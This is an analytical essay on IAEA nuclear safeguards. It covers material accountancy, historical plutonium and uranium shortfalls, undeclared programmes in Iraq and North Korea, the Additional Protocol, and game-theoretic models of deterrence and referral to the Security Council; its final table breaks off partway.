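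A seal holds a container shut so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Some seals are numbered devices on a loop of wire. Others have a fibre-optic cable and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and protects the record with cryptography. Cameras record the area while the inspectors are away. Seals and cameras together preserve continuity of knowledge, so if a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of the contents without repeating it.

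A broken seal, however, does not show that anyone has taken material. A worker may have broken it by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors have to measure the contents again to find out whether any is missing. Where remeasuring would be difficult, they normally use two devices, so that they do not have to remeasure if one fails.

Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras over the spent fuel pool and the route to the machine that chops up the fuel. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that seals and cameras cannot cover all the pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. Instruments that continuously monitor the solution in the tanks can help, because inspectors can ask about a drop in one tank that has no matching rise elsewhere. The American government laboratory PNNL (2010) lists solution monitoring among the remedies for Tokai, along with better volume measurements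 and a way to send independent samples to the IAEA's laboratories.

All this equipment has to be in the right places, so inspectors compare the plant with the state's declared design. A hidden pipe around a measuring point would let plutonium leave without being recorded as a shipment. According to PNNL, a 1987 plan to improve safeguards at Tokai stressed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* recounts that talks with the IAEA about Rokkasho began in 1988, when nobody had a model or guidelines for safeguarding a reprocessing plant of that size.

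Commercial secrecy can hinder such checks. When inspectors visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende in 2004, they found large parts of it hidden behind walls and coverings, and Brazil and the IAEA did not agree on access until later that year. For Rokkasho, Johnson suggested adding measures such as random inspections at short notice, which make it riskier to tamper with a plant between scheduled visits. Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet put these additions into practice.

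### What the method takes for granted

Accountancy works because matter is conserved. If a kilogram of plutonium is no longer in its can, it must be somewhere else. Reactors consume uranium, and one plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium, but these changes are predictable, so the operator can correct the books for them. The balance covers only material that has entered the books, however. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, pointed out that the operator of an enrichment plant could feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors had left and remove the product before they returned, and the declared material would still balance.

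The method also assumes that people can measure the material and know roughly how large their errors are. This assumption is safe for pure plutonium in a sealed can, but much less safe for plutonium in waste, where the IAEA expects an error of 25 per cent.

Plutonium emits neutrons at the same rate whether or not an inspector is measuring it, so a random sample can represent the rest of the stock, and repeated measurements reduce random error. But an operator who knew the inspectors' route could move cans from a store they had already checked to one they had not yet visited. Seals guard against this by preventing inspectors from counting the same material twice.

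Finally, the IAEA needs some data that the operator cannot alter. An operator that could change both the ledger and the inspectors' readings could produce whatever figure it liked for material unaccounted for (MUF). At Rokkasho, the IAEA has to share a laboratory with the operator, which Kuperman and colleagues regard as an opening for tampering. The operator's laboratory there analyses thousands of samples, both to run the plant and for safeguards, according to *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014).

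## When material is missing, can intent be shown?

A shortfall in the books can be the same number of kilograms whether a clerk made a mistake, powder settled in the pipes, a worker stole the material or a government ordered its removal. In *Plutonium Removals*, the U.S. Department of Energy lists seven innocent causes for the gaps in its own accounts, including residue in the equipment, waste too mixed to measure well, unmeasured spills and rounding errors. It adds that theft could still explain a small gap, so it investigates each one and also looks for break-ins and suspicious acts by staff. If it finds none, it considers theft less likely. Accounting and security checks can establish little more than that.

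### Tonnes missing in America

By 1994 the United States had 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than its books showed, equal to 2.5 per cent of all it had made. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reports that the gap had shrunk to 2.4 tonnes by 2009 because workers found 0.3 tonnes while closing the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford in Washington State. *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a companion history, gives a gap of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, out of 864 tonnes acquired by 1996. The gaps of 2.4 and 3.2 tonnes equal 300 of the IAEA's significant quantities (SQs) of plutonium and 128 of highly enriched uranium.

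The department thinks that old records understated how much plutonium left in waste. It attributes 0.8 of the 0.9 tonnes still missing at Rocky Flats to waste that the plant sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. About 68 per cent of the 1994 gap arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were cruder, and the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest gaps. Measurement error would produce this pattern, but theft could too, because a thief would also do best at a busy plant with poor instruments.

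### Apollo, Pennsylvania

The most notorious American shortfall was far smaller. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company, made reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, partly from highly enriched uranium that belonged to the government. In early 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran and regulated the American nuclear industry, found uranium missing in a routine inventory. A fuller survey that winter put the shortfall at 178 kg of uranium-235 over about eight years of operation, according to declassified papers collected in Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*. Known processing losses explained a little under half of it, but nobody could explain the other 93.8 kg, almost four SQs.

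NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, and some of its investors had close ties to Israel, which was then developing nuclear weapons. Yet the AEC told Congress in February 1966 that the case did not warrant an FBI inquiry. Its staff admitted privately that the accounting system rested on a "presumption of honesty" and might miss a deliberate diversion. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about his Israeli business, they did not ask him about the missing uranium. The Justice Department ordered the first investigation of the disappearance itself in 1976.

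In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) argue that Israel took the missing uranium. They point out that NUMEC lost a larger share of its uranium than comparable companies did, and that it regularly shipped nuclear goods to Israel without the AEC checking them. They also cite a visit to Apollo by four Israeli intelligence officers, but the visit was in September 1968, more than three years after the inventory, so it is weak evidence about the earlier loss.

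Their best evidence is isotopic. In 1968 the CIA reportedly found traces of uranium enriched to 97.7 per cent near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. Only the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, made uranium of that grade, all of it for naval reactor fuel, and NUMEC processed such fuel. The highly enriched uranium that the United States had legally supplied to Israel for a research reactor was enriched to 93 per cent.

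Charles Keller, the AEC official who oversaw NUMEC's accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that sloppy operations had probably lost most of the material. He thought removing even 50 kg would have required a great deal of collusion, though he added that a thief would choose exactly this kind of plant. Shapiro denied any diversion. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that in the spring of 1965 he had seen workers load canisters of the kind used for highly enriched uranium onto a truck, with a shipping order for Israel. But he had waited fifteen years to come forward and was in a dispute with the plant's later owner.

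The plant's decommissioning gave Keller some support. By 1982 the shortfall since 1957 had reached 463 kg. Workers had recovered 95 kg of this and estimated that another 31 kg was in the walls and floors, which left 337 kg missing. The 126 kg of residue is more than the amount that had puzzled the AEC in 1966. However, the plant kept handling this uranium until 1978, and nobody can tell how much of the residue was already there in 1966.

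In 1977 a White House aide called the CIA's case "persuasive, though not conclusive". Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that one was left with "a personal judgment—based on instinct". Congress's auditors completed a secret report in 1978, which became public in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists observed in *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) that the report only highlighted the mystery. Diversion still looks plausible, and the Dimona sample is hard to explain otherwise if the accounts of it are right. But those accounts are second-hand, and the CIA has never named the laboratory that did the analysis.

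Even a proven diversion would not fit the usual IAEA scenario. Apollo was outside IAEA safeguards, the suspects were a private company and a foreign government, and the state whose material went missing would have been the victim.

### Tokai: dust and arithmetic

In 1988 PNC, a Japanese state-funded company, opened a plant at Tokai to make fuel from plutonium and uranium. Staff handled the powder inside glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, and soon noticed plutonium sticking to the equipment. Kuperman and colleagues recount that PNC and the American laboratory at Los Alamos devised a way to measure the residue without opening the boxes, but the overall uncertainty was about 15 per cent. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached 69 kg, so the uncertainty was just over 10 kg. Even if all the missing material was residue, inspectors could not rule out with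 95 per cent confidence that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, and PNC resisted until a campaign group in Washington, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the shortfall public. On 10 May 1994 Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, as Nuclear Monitor reported in *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck," a PNC spokesman said. The company shut the plant and spent $100 million clearing out the old boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, eight years after the plant opened, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which was still at least one SQ.

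In January 2003 Japan's government announced that the older reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). This figure compared a measurement with a forecast, so it was not a MUF in the strict sense. The power companies had calculated how much plutonium their reactors formed, and the plant measured it only after dissolving the fuel. In a 2003 report on improving the accounts at Tokai, Japan's science ministry named errors in the reactor calculations as one of the main causes.

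By April the ministry had cut the figure to 59 kg, as The Japan Times reported in *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Of the rest, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into americium, and 12 kg had stuck to the metal tubes that held the fuel. Kuperman and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, because waste is hard to measure. Still, 59 kg is less than 0.9 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, which is within the error the IAEA expects of such plants, though it is also more than seven SQs.

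### A leak at Sellafield and a surplus in Provence

In 2004, a pipe began to leak at Thorp, the reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England. The pipe fed one of the two tanks in which the operator measured incoming material. About eight months later, in March 2005, the company's safeguards staff noticed that the amount reaching the tanks did not match the fuel that had come in, and finding the leak took another month. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium (nearly 24 SQs), had collected inside the plant. Inspectors from Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had access to the same accounts and also missed the leak.

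The accountants noticed the loss before any of the safety detectors registered it, though several detectors were not working. They still missed the one-month goal by months. Until someone found the liquid, the accounts would have looked the same if it had been stolen.

At Cadarache in southern France, by contrast, a plutonium fuel plant held more material than its operator had estimated. When the plant closed in 2004, the operator, Areva, estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. In October 2009, when the clean-up crew had collected 22 kg and expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg, the French nuclear safety authority halted the work. The extra plutonium had probably built up over many years. Euratom had complained in 2002 of an "unacceptable" amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) at the plant, and the question took about two years to settle. The operator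 attributed that discrepancy to differences in measuring methods and badly defined old records.

The surplus plutonium had not been stolen, but if someone had removed those 31 kg from the boxes before the clean-up, the crew would have found only the 8 kg that Areva had predicted.

### "Or for purposes unknown"

The model safeguards agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not prove what anyone wanted the material for. Carlson considers the phrase essential because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. At most they will find signs of work that might lead to one, so a rule that required proof of purpose would never apply.

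However, the phrase does not mean that all missing material counts as diverted. In Carlson's view, the IAEA's Board of Governors cannot infer that the purpose was a weapon just because the purpose is unknown. He thinks the Board should apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, and seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

Whether diversion requires intent depends on how it is defined, and governments have never agreed on a definition. The IAEA's 2001 glossary described diversion under these agreements as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded plant. Under that definition, the removal is enough, whatever the motive. Carlson finds this too narrow. He defines diversion as using material for a forbidden purpose, whether or not anyone has moved or declared it, and notes that the IAEA's first definition,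 in 1961, also depended on military purpose. Because a purpose is an intention, his definition makes intent part of diversion. But he would let the IAEA infer intent from the available facts, so a state could not defend itself by saying that it had not yet put its plutonium into a bomb.

If an employee steals plutonium to sell, the theft is diversion under the glossary's wording, even if the government is appalled. Under Carlson's definition it is not obviously diversion, since the state has not used anything for a weapon. In 1980 the IAEA took the broader view, and *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* counted operators and individuals as possible diverters along with states. Carlson's definition fits the NPT better, because the treaty forbids weapons and does not mention gaps in accounts. The glossary's definition is easier to apply, because an inspector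 can detect that material was removed but has no instrument to determine why.

The diplomats who drafted the model agreement expected proof to be scarce. Carlson relies on a review that American participants in the negotiations wrote in 1984. According to the review, this is why paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state when the IAEA cannot verify that there was no diversion, "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". The drafters added the state's right to reassure the Board first as protection against reports over trivial matters. The review is one country's account, although participants from other states checked it. The IAEA's own records of the talks remain closed.

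This standard is much lower than the balance of probabilities, and Carlson does not quite reconcile the two. Taken literally, paragraph 19 would have allowed the Board to report Japan in 1994, when the measurements at Tokai could not exclude the loss of an SQ. The Board did not do so, presumably because Japan had a believable explanation and eventually opened the boxes. The Board was similarly lenient when South Korea and Egypt failed to declare some of their nuclear work. Carlson attributes those failures partly to poor training and weak regulators.

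### What has settled such cases

Cleaning out the equipment has done the most to settle doubts. At Tokai, it revealed that the missing plutonium was dust left in the equipment, but this took more than two years after the shortfall became public and cost a great deal of money. A cleanout also can't prove theft. If the material isn't found, investigators still don't know whether someone stole it, as happened at Apollo.

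Documents and fresh samples help in much the same way. Old shipping records explained most of the gap at Rocky Flats. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks at the Tokai reprocessing plant, so it did not have to rely on the operator's account of what was in them.

To show that someone took material, investigators generally need evidence from outside the plant. Isotope analysis can link a trace of uranium to the factory that enriched it, but not to the person who took it. Intelligence might fill that gap, but it is hard to use. A CIA official told Senator John Glenn in 1977 that the CIA had wanted to improve an estimate, while the FBI needed a case for court. The CIA had not given the FBI everything it knew about NUMEC, and conceded that it had no facts that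 would stand up at trial.

### Do inspectors judge what a state intends?

Safeguards inspections produce measurements, discrepancies and questions that the state has or has not answered, not a judgement on the state's intentions. Inspectors do assume a hostile intention when they plan their work, but they assume it of every country, so the assumption is not evidence about any particular one.

The IAEA came closest to a verdict on intent in the case of the 206 kg at Tokai, when its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that the agency "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted". If diversion includes a purpose, he was saying something about what Japan did not intend. But he did not cite Japan's good character, and he expected the corrected amounts to agree with the agency's own measurements.

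Governments do consider a state's character. In 2011 inspectors at an Iranian laboratory measured an amount of natural uranium that differed by 19.8 kg from what the operator had declared. That is about a five-hundredth of an SQ, whereas the shortfall at Tokai had been 25 SQs. Yet Kuperman and colleagues cite the Iranian discrepancy as a sign that diversion there was "not merely hypothetical", and credit Japan with good faith. They may well be right about both countries, but they did not base these judgments on the quantities involved.

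The IAEA was more careful. It reported in August 2012 that further analysis and Iran's explanations had reduced the discrepancy, and that it would keep working on the rest. It also said it could still verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material. But without more cooperation from Iran, it could not give credible assurance that the country had no undeclared material.

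## What if a state never declares its material?

A state's declaration is correct if the declared material exists, in the stated amounts, where the state says it is. It is complete only if the state has left nothing out. A government could keep perfect records for a civil reactor while using a building the IAEA did not know about to enrich uranium for a bomb, and its material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero.

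Bytchkov and Carlson find two tasks for the IAEA in paragraph 2 of the model agreement. It has to make sure that safeguards apply to all the material in a state's peaceful activities, and it has to verify that none of that material goes to weapons. But paragraph 28, which calls for timely detection of diversion, deals only with the second task. Inspectors had no technical goal for the first until around 2000.

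Before 1991, IAEA safeguards worked plant by plant. On routine inspections, inspectors had access only to agreed points inside declared plants, and they did not inspect countries with no declared material. Each year the IAEA concluded that "nuclear material placed under safeguards" had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for, which was easy to mistake for a conclusion about the whole country.

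Under paragraphs 73 and 77, the agency can request a special inspection, with access to other places, if it considers the state's information inadequate. Before 1991 it had never used this power at an undeclared site, and it had little information about where to look.

### Iraq's other buildings

IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre near Baghdad. In other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. Iraq then built a larger enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant used calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with a magnetic field. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and later abandoned the method as inefficient. Iraq was also building a second calutron plant, developing centrifuges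 with foreign help and working on a weapon design.

The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council gave IAEA inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, guards near Fallujah kept a team out of a military site, but the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with calutron parts while soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July. In September another team found documents on the weapon design, and Iraq held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to give the documents back.

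The calutrons had so far produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, some of it from undeclared uranium irradiated in a reactor under IAEA inspection. The amount was far below one significant quantity, but safeguards had missed it.

Accountancy worked better for the declared material. In November 1990 inspectors found all of Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel in place. But in 1995 Iraq revealed that it had started a crash programme after invading Kuwait to turn this fuel into a single bomb. The war interrupted the programme. In 1983 the IAEA had dismissed this kind of abrupt diversion as unlikely.

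### North Korea's ninety grams

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its nuclear centre in Yongbyon. Inspectors took samples from the reprocessing plant there, including dust from the glove boxes, to check this account.

Plutonium carries a kind of clock. The isotope that decays into americium, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After t years, the ratio between the two is

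americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This gives about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. The samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, they should all have had the same age. The plutonium in the waste also had a different isotopic composition from the plutonium the inspectors had seen, so some of the waste must have come from a batch that North Korea had not shown them.

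The declared history was therefore false, but the samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste from earlier reprocessing, and that waste could have helped inspectors calculate the total. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

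Inspectors could also have checked the reactor's history by measuring selected fuel rods still inside it, to learn whether they were from the original load or had replaced fuel that North Korea had secretly removed. But in the spring of 1994 the operator unloaded some 8,000 rods without letting the IAEA set aside the ones it needed, and most of the evidence was lost.

North Korea's case is more encouraging for inspectors than Iraq's, because they found the inconsistency themselves, at a declared plant, within months of arriving. But they still needed another country's satellite images to work out where to look next, and North Korea's permission to go there.

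### Dust, satellite images and the Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA started a reform plan called Programme 93+2, which was meant to take two years. The agency introduced some of the measures, including routine environmental sampling, under its existing powers. To take a sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. A laboratory then searches the cloth for uranium and plutonium particles, often only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and measures their isotopes. Even well-run enrichment and reprocessing plants release such particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all. If a plant declares enrichment to 5 per cent and a particle contains 60 per cent uranium-235, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

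Like a broken seal, a particle gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it does not show how much material was present, or even that anyone processed it in that room. The particle may have arrived on someone's clothes or on second-hand equipment, as happened in Iran with imported centrifuge parts.

Satellite images can show construction, new fences or steam from a cooling tower, but not what is happening under a roof. The IAEA once depended on governments for these images and now buys its own. It bought more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about eight a day for the whole world, so analysts still need some idea of where to look.

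Other parts of the reform required new legal powers. The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997, and each state decides whether to accept it. A state that accepts must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, and its research on the fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. It must also report the manufacture and export of certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotors. A hidden enrichment plant would need uranium, machines and specialists, and the wider declaration gives analysts more chances to notice that some of them are unaccounted for.

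The protocol also introduced complementary access, which lets inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere. If the state can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, for instance by offering a neighbouring location. The state may hide commercial secrets and sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA may not use these visits to check the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so complementary access is much narrower than a right to search the country.

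The protocol has helped uncover some undeclared nuclear material. While preparing its first declaration in 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers. The IAEA reported in June 2025 that inspectors had used complementary access to visit three undeclared locations in Iran and had found man-made uranium particles there.

Safeguards did less well in Syria, which had no Additional Protocol. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Inspectors had found uranium particles there in 2008, but they knew where to look only because of the bombing and an American intelligence briefing. Swipes and satellite images seem much more useful for testing a suspicion than for raising one.

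### Planning by route

Around 2000, the agency also developed "integrated safeguards", under which it could make fewer checks on a state's declared material if it had good evidence that the state had no hidden plants. For example, inspectors who are confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant can check its spent fuel less often.

The state-level concept, which the IAEA introduced in 2004, extends this reasoning to all the routes a country could take to acquire weapon material. Analysts consider whether a state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant to make undeclared material, or do everything in secret. Most plausible routes combine these.

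A country with a power reactor, a uranium mine and no enrichment or reprocessing plant could divert spent fuel and separate the plutonium in a hidden plant. It could also divert uranium ore and build hidden plants to purify and enrich it. Or it could put undeclared uranium into a research reactor and extract the plutonium in a shielded laboratory. For each route, analysts work out which steps the country can carry out now, how long the missing ones would take and where inspectors could detect them. A visit to the mine might then be more useful than another count of the spent fuel.

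Bytchkov and Carlson give an example of the savings. The old rules required inspectors to verify the fuel inventory of an ordinary power reactor every year, although most such reactors go more than twelve months between refuellings. Refuelling is the best time for the check because the reactor is open and inspectors can see the fuel. Under the state-level concept, they can wait until then, provided they are satisfied with their checks on the other steps towards obtaining plutonium.

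The IAEA checks spent fuel less often in a country that it concludes has no reprocessing plant. This saves work, but if the conclusion is wrong, the agency will both miss the plant and check the fuel less often. Under the old rules, it wasted effort on countries that could not have used the material, but its checks at declared plants did not depend on its being right about undeclared ones.

### Can planners leave motives out?

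The IAEA introduced the concept with little explanation, and for years the Board had only brief outlines of it in the annual safeguards reports for 2004 and 2005. In 2012 Russia and several other states objected that the Board had never properly reviewed or approved it. They also feared that if the agency treated countries differently, its staff would judge governments' motives, perhaps using intelligence from rival states, and that unpopular countries would get more inspections for political reasons.

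The IAEA replied in two reports, in 2013 and 2014, that it relies on objective technical factors. These are the state's type of agreement and current safeguards conclusion, its fuel cycle and technical abilities, the quality of its national accounting system, the measures inspectors can use there, its cooperation with the agency, and the agency's past experience in the country. The list doesn't include alliances, ideology or any supposed wish for a bomb. After long consultations, the Board "took note" of the second report in September 2014, which is less than approving it. The IAEA's General Conference of member states welcomed the clarifications.

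The reply is convincing about route analysis, which depends on what a country could do with its plants and skills, but less convincing about cooperation. If a government refuses a request it may legally refuse, IAEA staff must decide whether to count the refusal against it, and an unfriendly government will probably refuse more often. The worry about intelligence also has some basis, since the United States supplied the images that led to the request for a special inspection in North Korea.

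Applying the same rules to every state also produced a bias. Before 1991 the agency spent much of its inspection effort on Japan, West Germany and Canada because they had large civil nuclear industries, while Iraq, with little declared material, received few visits. If inspections are allocated without considering what a country could be hiding, they will concentrate on the countries that declare the most. The critics were right to demand published criteria, but returning to uniform inspections would have made it harder to find another secret program like Iraq's.

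### Seventy-five broader conclusions

The IAEA reports the results each year in its Safeguards Statement. The best result, the "broader conclusion", is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To reach it, the agency needs an Additional Protocol in force and must have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The narrower conclusion covers only declared material. El Balad (2026), an Egyptian news site, reported the statement for 2025, which covered 182 states with comprehensive agreements:

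| Situation of the state | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All material in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material in peaceful use |
| No Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material in peaceful use |
| Outdated small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None for material at several plants |

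The narrower conclusion is therefore still more common, with 95 states against 75 for the broader one. The broader group has grown slowly, from 70 states in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, to 75 in 2024, when the IAEA added Morocco. From 2018 to 2025, the number of states with both agreements in force rose from 129 to 138.

Small quantities protocols are for countries with little or no nuclear material, and they suspend most safeguards procedures. The Board tightened the standard text in 2005, but eleven countries still have the old version. According to the IAEA, the old version exempts them from even an initial report on their nuclear material, so inspectors have no declaration to check. In 2018 the agency still drew one of its two safeguards conclusions for each of the 174 states with comprehensive agreements. It now refuses to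 draw a conclusion for states with the old version, which looks more honest.

The IAEA can draw a narrower conclusion about a state without accusing it of anything. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Ukraine again did not receive the broader conclusion because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The IAEA had found no sign of a weapons programme there.

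The broader conclusion also does not prove that a country has nothing hidden. As Bytchkov and Carlson describe it, the reasoning is that a violation should leave detectable traces, so inspectors who find none may conclude that the state is complying. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the inspectors were to find the traces. They can calculate this probability for a store of plutonium cans because they have a list of the cans. Nobody has a list of undeclared plants, so the IAEA cannot calculate a comparable probability of finding one.

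Even if a state declares all its material, paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets it withdraw some from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, which may run on highly enriched uranium. No state without nuclear weapons has done so yet, but the European Union reports that several that are planning nuclear-powered vessels are discussing with the IAEA how safeguards would work.

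## Does the risk of detection deter states, and what follows a finding?

The risk of early detection can deter a government only if detection would have consequences that the government wants to avoid. IAEA inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but other governments decide what happens afterwards. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned the first serious models of inspection as a game between two players.

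### A game between an inspector and a state

In the version that Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies to arms control treaties, a state either complies or cheats. Complying is worth 0 to it. Cheating is worth G if nobody detects it and costs the state S if somebody does. If p is the probability of detection, the state can expect this from cheating:

(1 − p) × G − p × S

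It does better by complying when the result is below zero, which means

p > G / (G + S)

Suppose a government values a secret bomb's worth of plutonium at 6 and expects to lose 4 if it is detected, in arbitrary units. It then expects to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent. At a 70 per cent chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, so the government stays honest. At 50 per cent, the expected value is +1, so it cheats.

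The formula also gives the penalty needed for each chance of detection. With a 90 per cent chance, a penalty of just over a ninth of G is enough. At 50 per cent the penalty has to be more than G, and at 20 per cent more than four times G. In the earlier example of a big reprocessing plant, taking 8 kg of plutonium had a 6 per cent chance of triggering an accounting alarm. If a state had only that alarm to fear, the penalty would have to be nearly sixteen times G.

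Avenhaus uses similar mathematics for ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where passengers can look up the fine, but there is no published penalty for diverting plutonium. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish technical parameters, such as detection probability, from political ones, which describe how much each side values the possible outcomes. Better instruments can raise the detection probability, p, but don't change the penalty, S.

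Honesty can have a price too. If inspectors sometimes raise a false alarm, even a complying state expects some loss, L, and the threshold becomes

p > (G + L) / (G + S)

In Avenhaus's model, L is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the state's loss from one. With a 5 per cent chance and a loss of 1, the threshold in the example rises only from 60 to 60.5 per cent. But if the state lost 4 by complying, as much as it loses by being detected, the threshold would be 100 per cent and no inspection could deter it.

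False alarms also give inspectors a reason to skip inspecting a state they trust completely, and the state could then cheat without risk of detection. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to announce a plan in advance and be believed. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which allows a state to divert material in several steps, also finds that an inspector gains by committing to a plan first. The IAEA's practice of inspecting trusted countries as well as suspicious ones looks like such a commitment.

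According to Avenhaus, officials and political scientists often object that these models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He answers that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would gain or lose by cheating. That seems right, but it is doubtful that a real government knows p or could put a number on S.

### Caught too late

Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, assume that late detection is worth the same to the state as no detection. Under that assumption, only timely detection counts towards p. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a diversion, but notice it in time in only half of those cases, p is 40 per cent, and the government in the example cheats.

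Avenhaus also has a gentler version, in which the state's gain grows steadily until someone detects the diversion. Suppose the government in the example gains 6 over a full year, so half a point a month, and immediate detection costs it 4. The gain eats into the penalty:

| Time until detection | Net cost to the state | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 60% |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 71% |
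| 6 months | 1 | 86% |
| 8 months | 0 | 100% |

The last column shows the result of the first formula with the smaller penalty. After eight months, the state gains more than it loses even if inspectors are certain to catch it.

A state that inspectors catch early may lose its material and suffer sanctions without getting a bomb. If it already has a bomb, it may keep it despite the sanctions, and other governments have to be more careful about attacking it. The IAEA's timeliness goals cover only the time until detection, not any delay in how governments respond.

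### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

Inspectors resolve most discrepancies themselves, because the operator or the state can explain them. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the agency, the Director General can take the matter to the 35-country Board of Governors. Under paragraph 18 of the model agreement, the Board may call on the state to take any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, such as opening a building or handing over records, even if a legal dispute is unresolved.

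The next step is a report to the Security Council under paragraph 19, which refers to Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. The Board can choose whether to report mere uncertainty, but the Statute formally leaves it no choice once it finds non-compliance. It "shall" then call on the state to put it right and "shall" report it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

Neither text sets a deadline, and the Board has used that freedom. *Paris Negotiations Update 16* (Lewis, 2004) describes how Iran avoided a referral in November 2004 by freezing its enrichment work under a deal with Britain, France and Germany. The Board's resolution called the freeze voluntary, as Iran had demanded. The United States had wanted an automatic referral if Iran broke the freeze. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the finding the following February.

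The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of material it has supplied and suspend a country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, which takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. The IAEA's Board decides such matters by majority, without vetoes, so it can vote against a state and one of those five countries can still block sanctions.

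### Seven referrals

The Board has reported six states to the Security Council over safeguards, Iran in two separate rounds:

| State | First open sign | Referral | Time between | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991: inspectors photograph enrichment parts | July 1991 | 1 month | Inspectors dismantled the programme under the Gulf War ceasefire |
| Romania | 1992: new government admits its predecessor's secret plutonium work | June 1992 | Months | No penalty |
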